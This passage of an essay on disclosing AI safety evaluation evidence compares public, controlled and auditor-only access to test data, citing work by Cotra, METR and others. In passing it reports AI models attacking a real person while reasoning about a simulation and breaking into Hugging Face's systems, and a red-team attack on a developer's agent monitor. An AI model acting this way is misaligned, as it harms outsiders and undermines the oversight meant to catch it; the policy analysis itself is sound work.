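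Another problem is that Simula's own summary gives the sevenfold increase without the rates. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold, but a customer would react to them very differently.

A company could also use the conditions as an excuse to dismiss any bad result, saying that it happened in a test or that the model believed it was in one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a simulation while the model was attacking a real person.

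Adding context does not solve these problems, because whoever writes it can slant it too. Access to the underlying data helps more, because other people can then try a different comparison or count. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in Anthropic's card because they depended on internal tools, expensive computing or settings that the public can't use. Those results may be correct, but readers have to take them on trust. Simula added that the problem was common across the industry and that Anthropic gave more information than its competitors in some areas.

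### Who should see the underlying data

A developer can publish everything except personal details, publish a summary and let approved researchers see the rest, or show the data only to auditors.

| Arrangement | What the public gets | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Results, methods and records | Anyone | May reveal trade secrets, ways to attack the system or the test questions |
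| Public summary, controlled access | Results, conditions and a short account of each serious failure | Approved researchers | Someone has to decide whom to approve |
| Auditors only | At most a verdict | The auditors | Outsiders can't tell a rigorous auditor from a friendly one |

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Ajeya Cotra contributes to investigations by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Cotra thinks that companies' safety claims are still too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute, and that the field first needs much more concrete evidence about what models do and which safeguards work.

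Cotra gives three reasons for making the evidence public. Competitors need enough detail to copy a safeguard and test it on their own models, and legal and social obstacles make that detail hard to share privately. Outside scientists could join the discussion, and unlike company employees, they have little to gain from faster development. Other people could judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient one.

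The misinterpretation argument hardly affects the first of these reasons. An engineer at a rival company who wants to copy a monitoring system will not panic at a failure rate and needs more than a one-line verdict.

The case for limited access is strongest when the evaluator needs information that no company would publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving outside evaluators the same kind of access to a developer's systems, staff and documents that an employee has, usually in the developer's offices. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Publishing those weaknesses before Anthropic had fixed them could have helped someone exploit them.

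Developers may also fear that an evaluator will come across trade secrets or uncover misconduct that leads to lawsuits. If everything an evaluator saw became public, a cautious developer would show the evaluator less. Both the evaluator and the public might then learn less than they would have under a promise of confidentiality.

This is a good argument for keeping some records confidential, but not the findings. An auditor's conclusions may rest on less access than readers assume. METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. They could not question the model involved, and the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Readers who received only their conclusions would not know about these limits.

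Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer would see each report before publication and could remove sensitive information on narrowly defined grounds, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. The evaluator would control the rest of the text and state whether anything removed was material to the conclusions.

Parts of this middle arrangement already exist. During the July investigation, a small number of researchers at the UK institute and Anthropic read the full transcripts, and a larger group read redacted copies. The institute is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks for its own earlier incidents, and the two can extend that period. In medicine, *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* lists one European policy for publishing trial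 data and another for giving people documents on request.

Self-driving companies could do something similar. Researchers at Cornell interviewed 12 people who work on safety at these companies and found that they saw crash data as a competitive advantage, partly because companies can use it to train their software. *Why companies don't share AV crash data* (Kelley, 2025) reports the researchers' suggestion that companies publish the facts of a crash but withhold the raw video, which would reveal how their technology works. Universities could hold more detailed data. *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) also favors sharing through a trusted body, and argues that companies owe the public this information because they test their cars on roads where other people bear some of the risk.

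Even Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff will always leave gaps in disclosure. METR published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but withheld its prompts and code. The counts, conditions and limits in an entry like the invented one above are seldom sensitive, so a developer can usually publish them in full. Transcripts are more likely to contain personal details or a method of attack, so controlled access makes the most sense for them.
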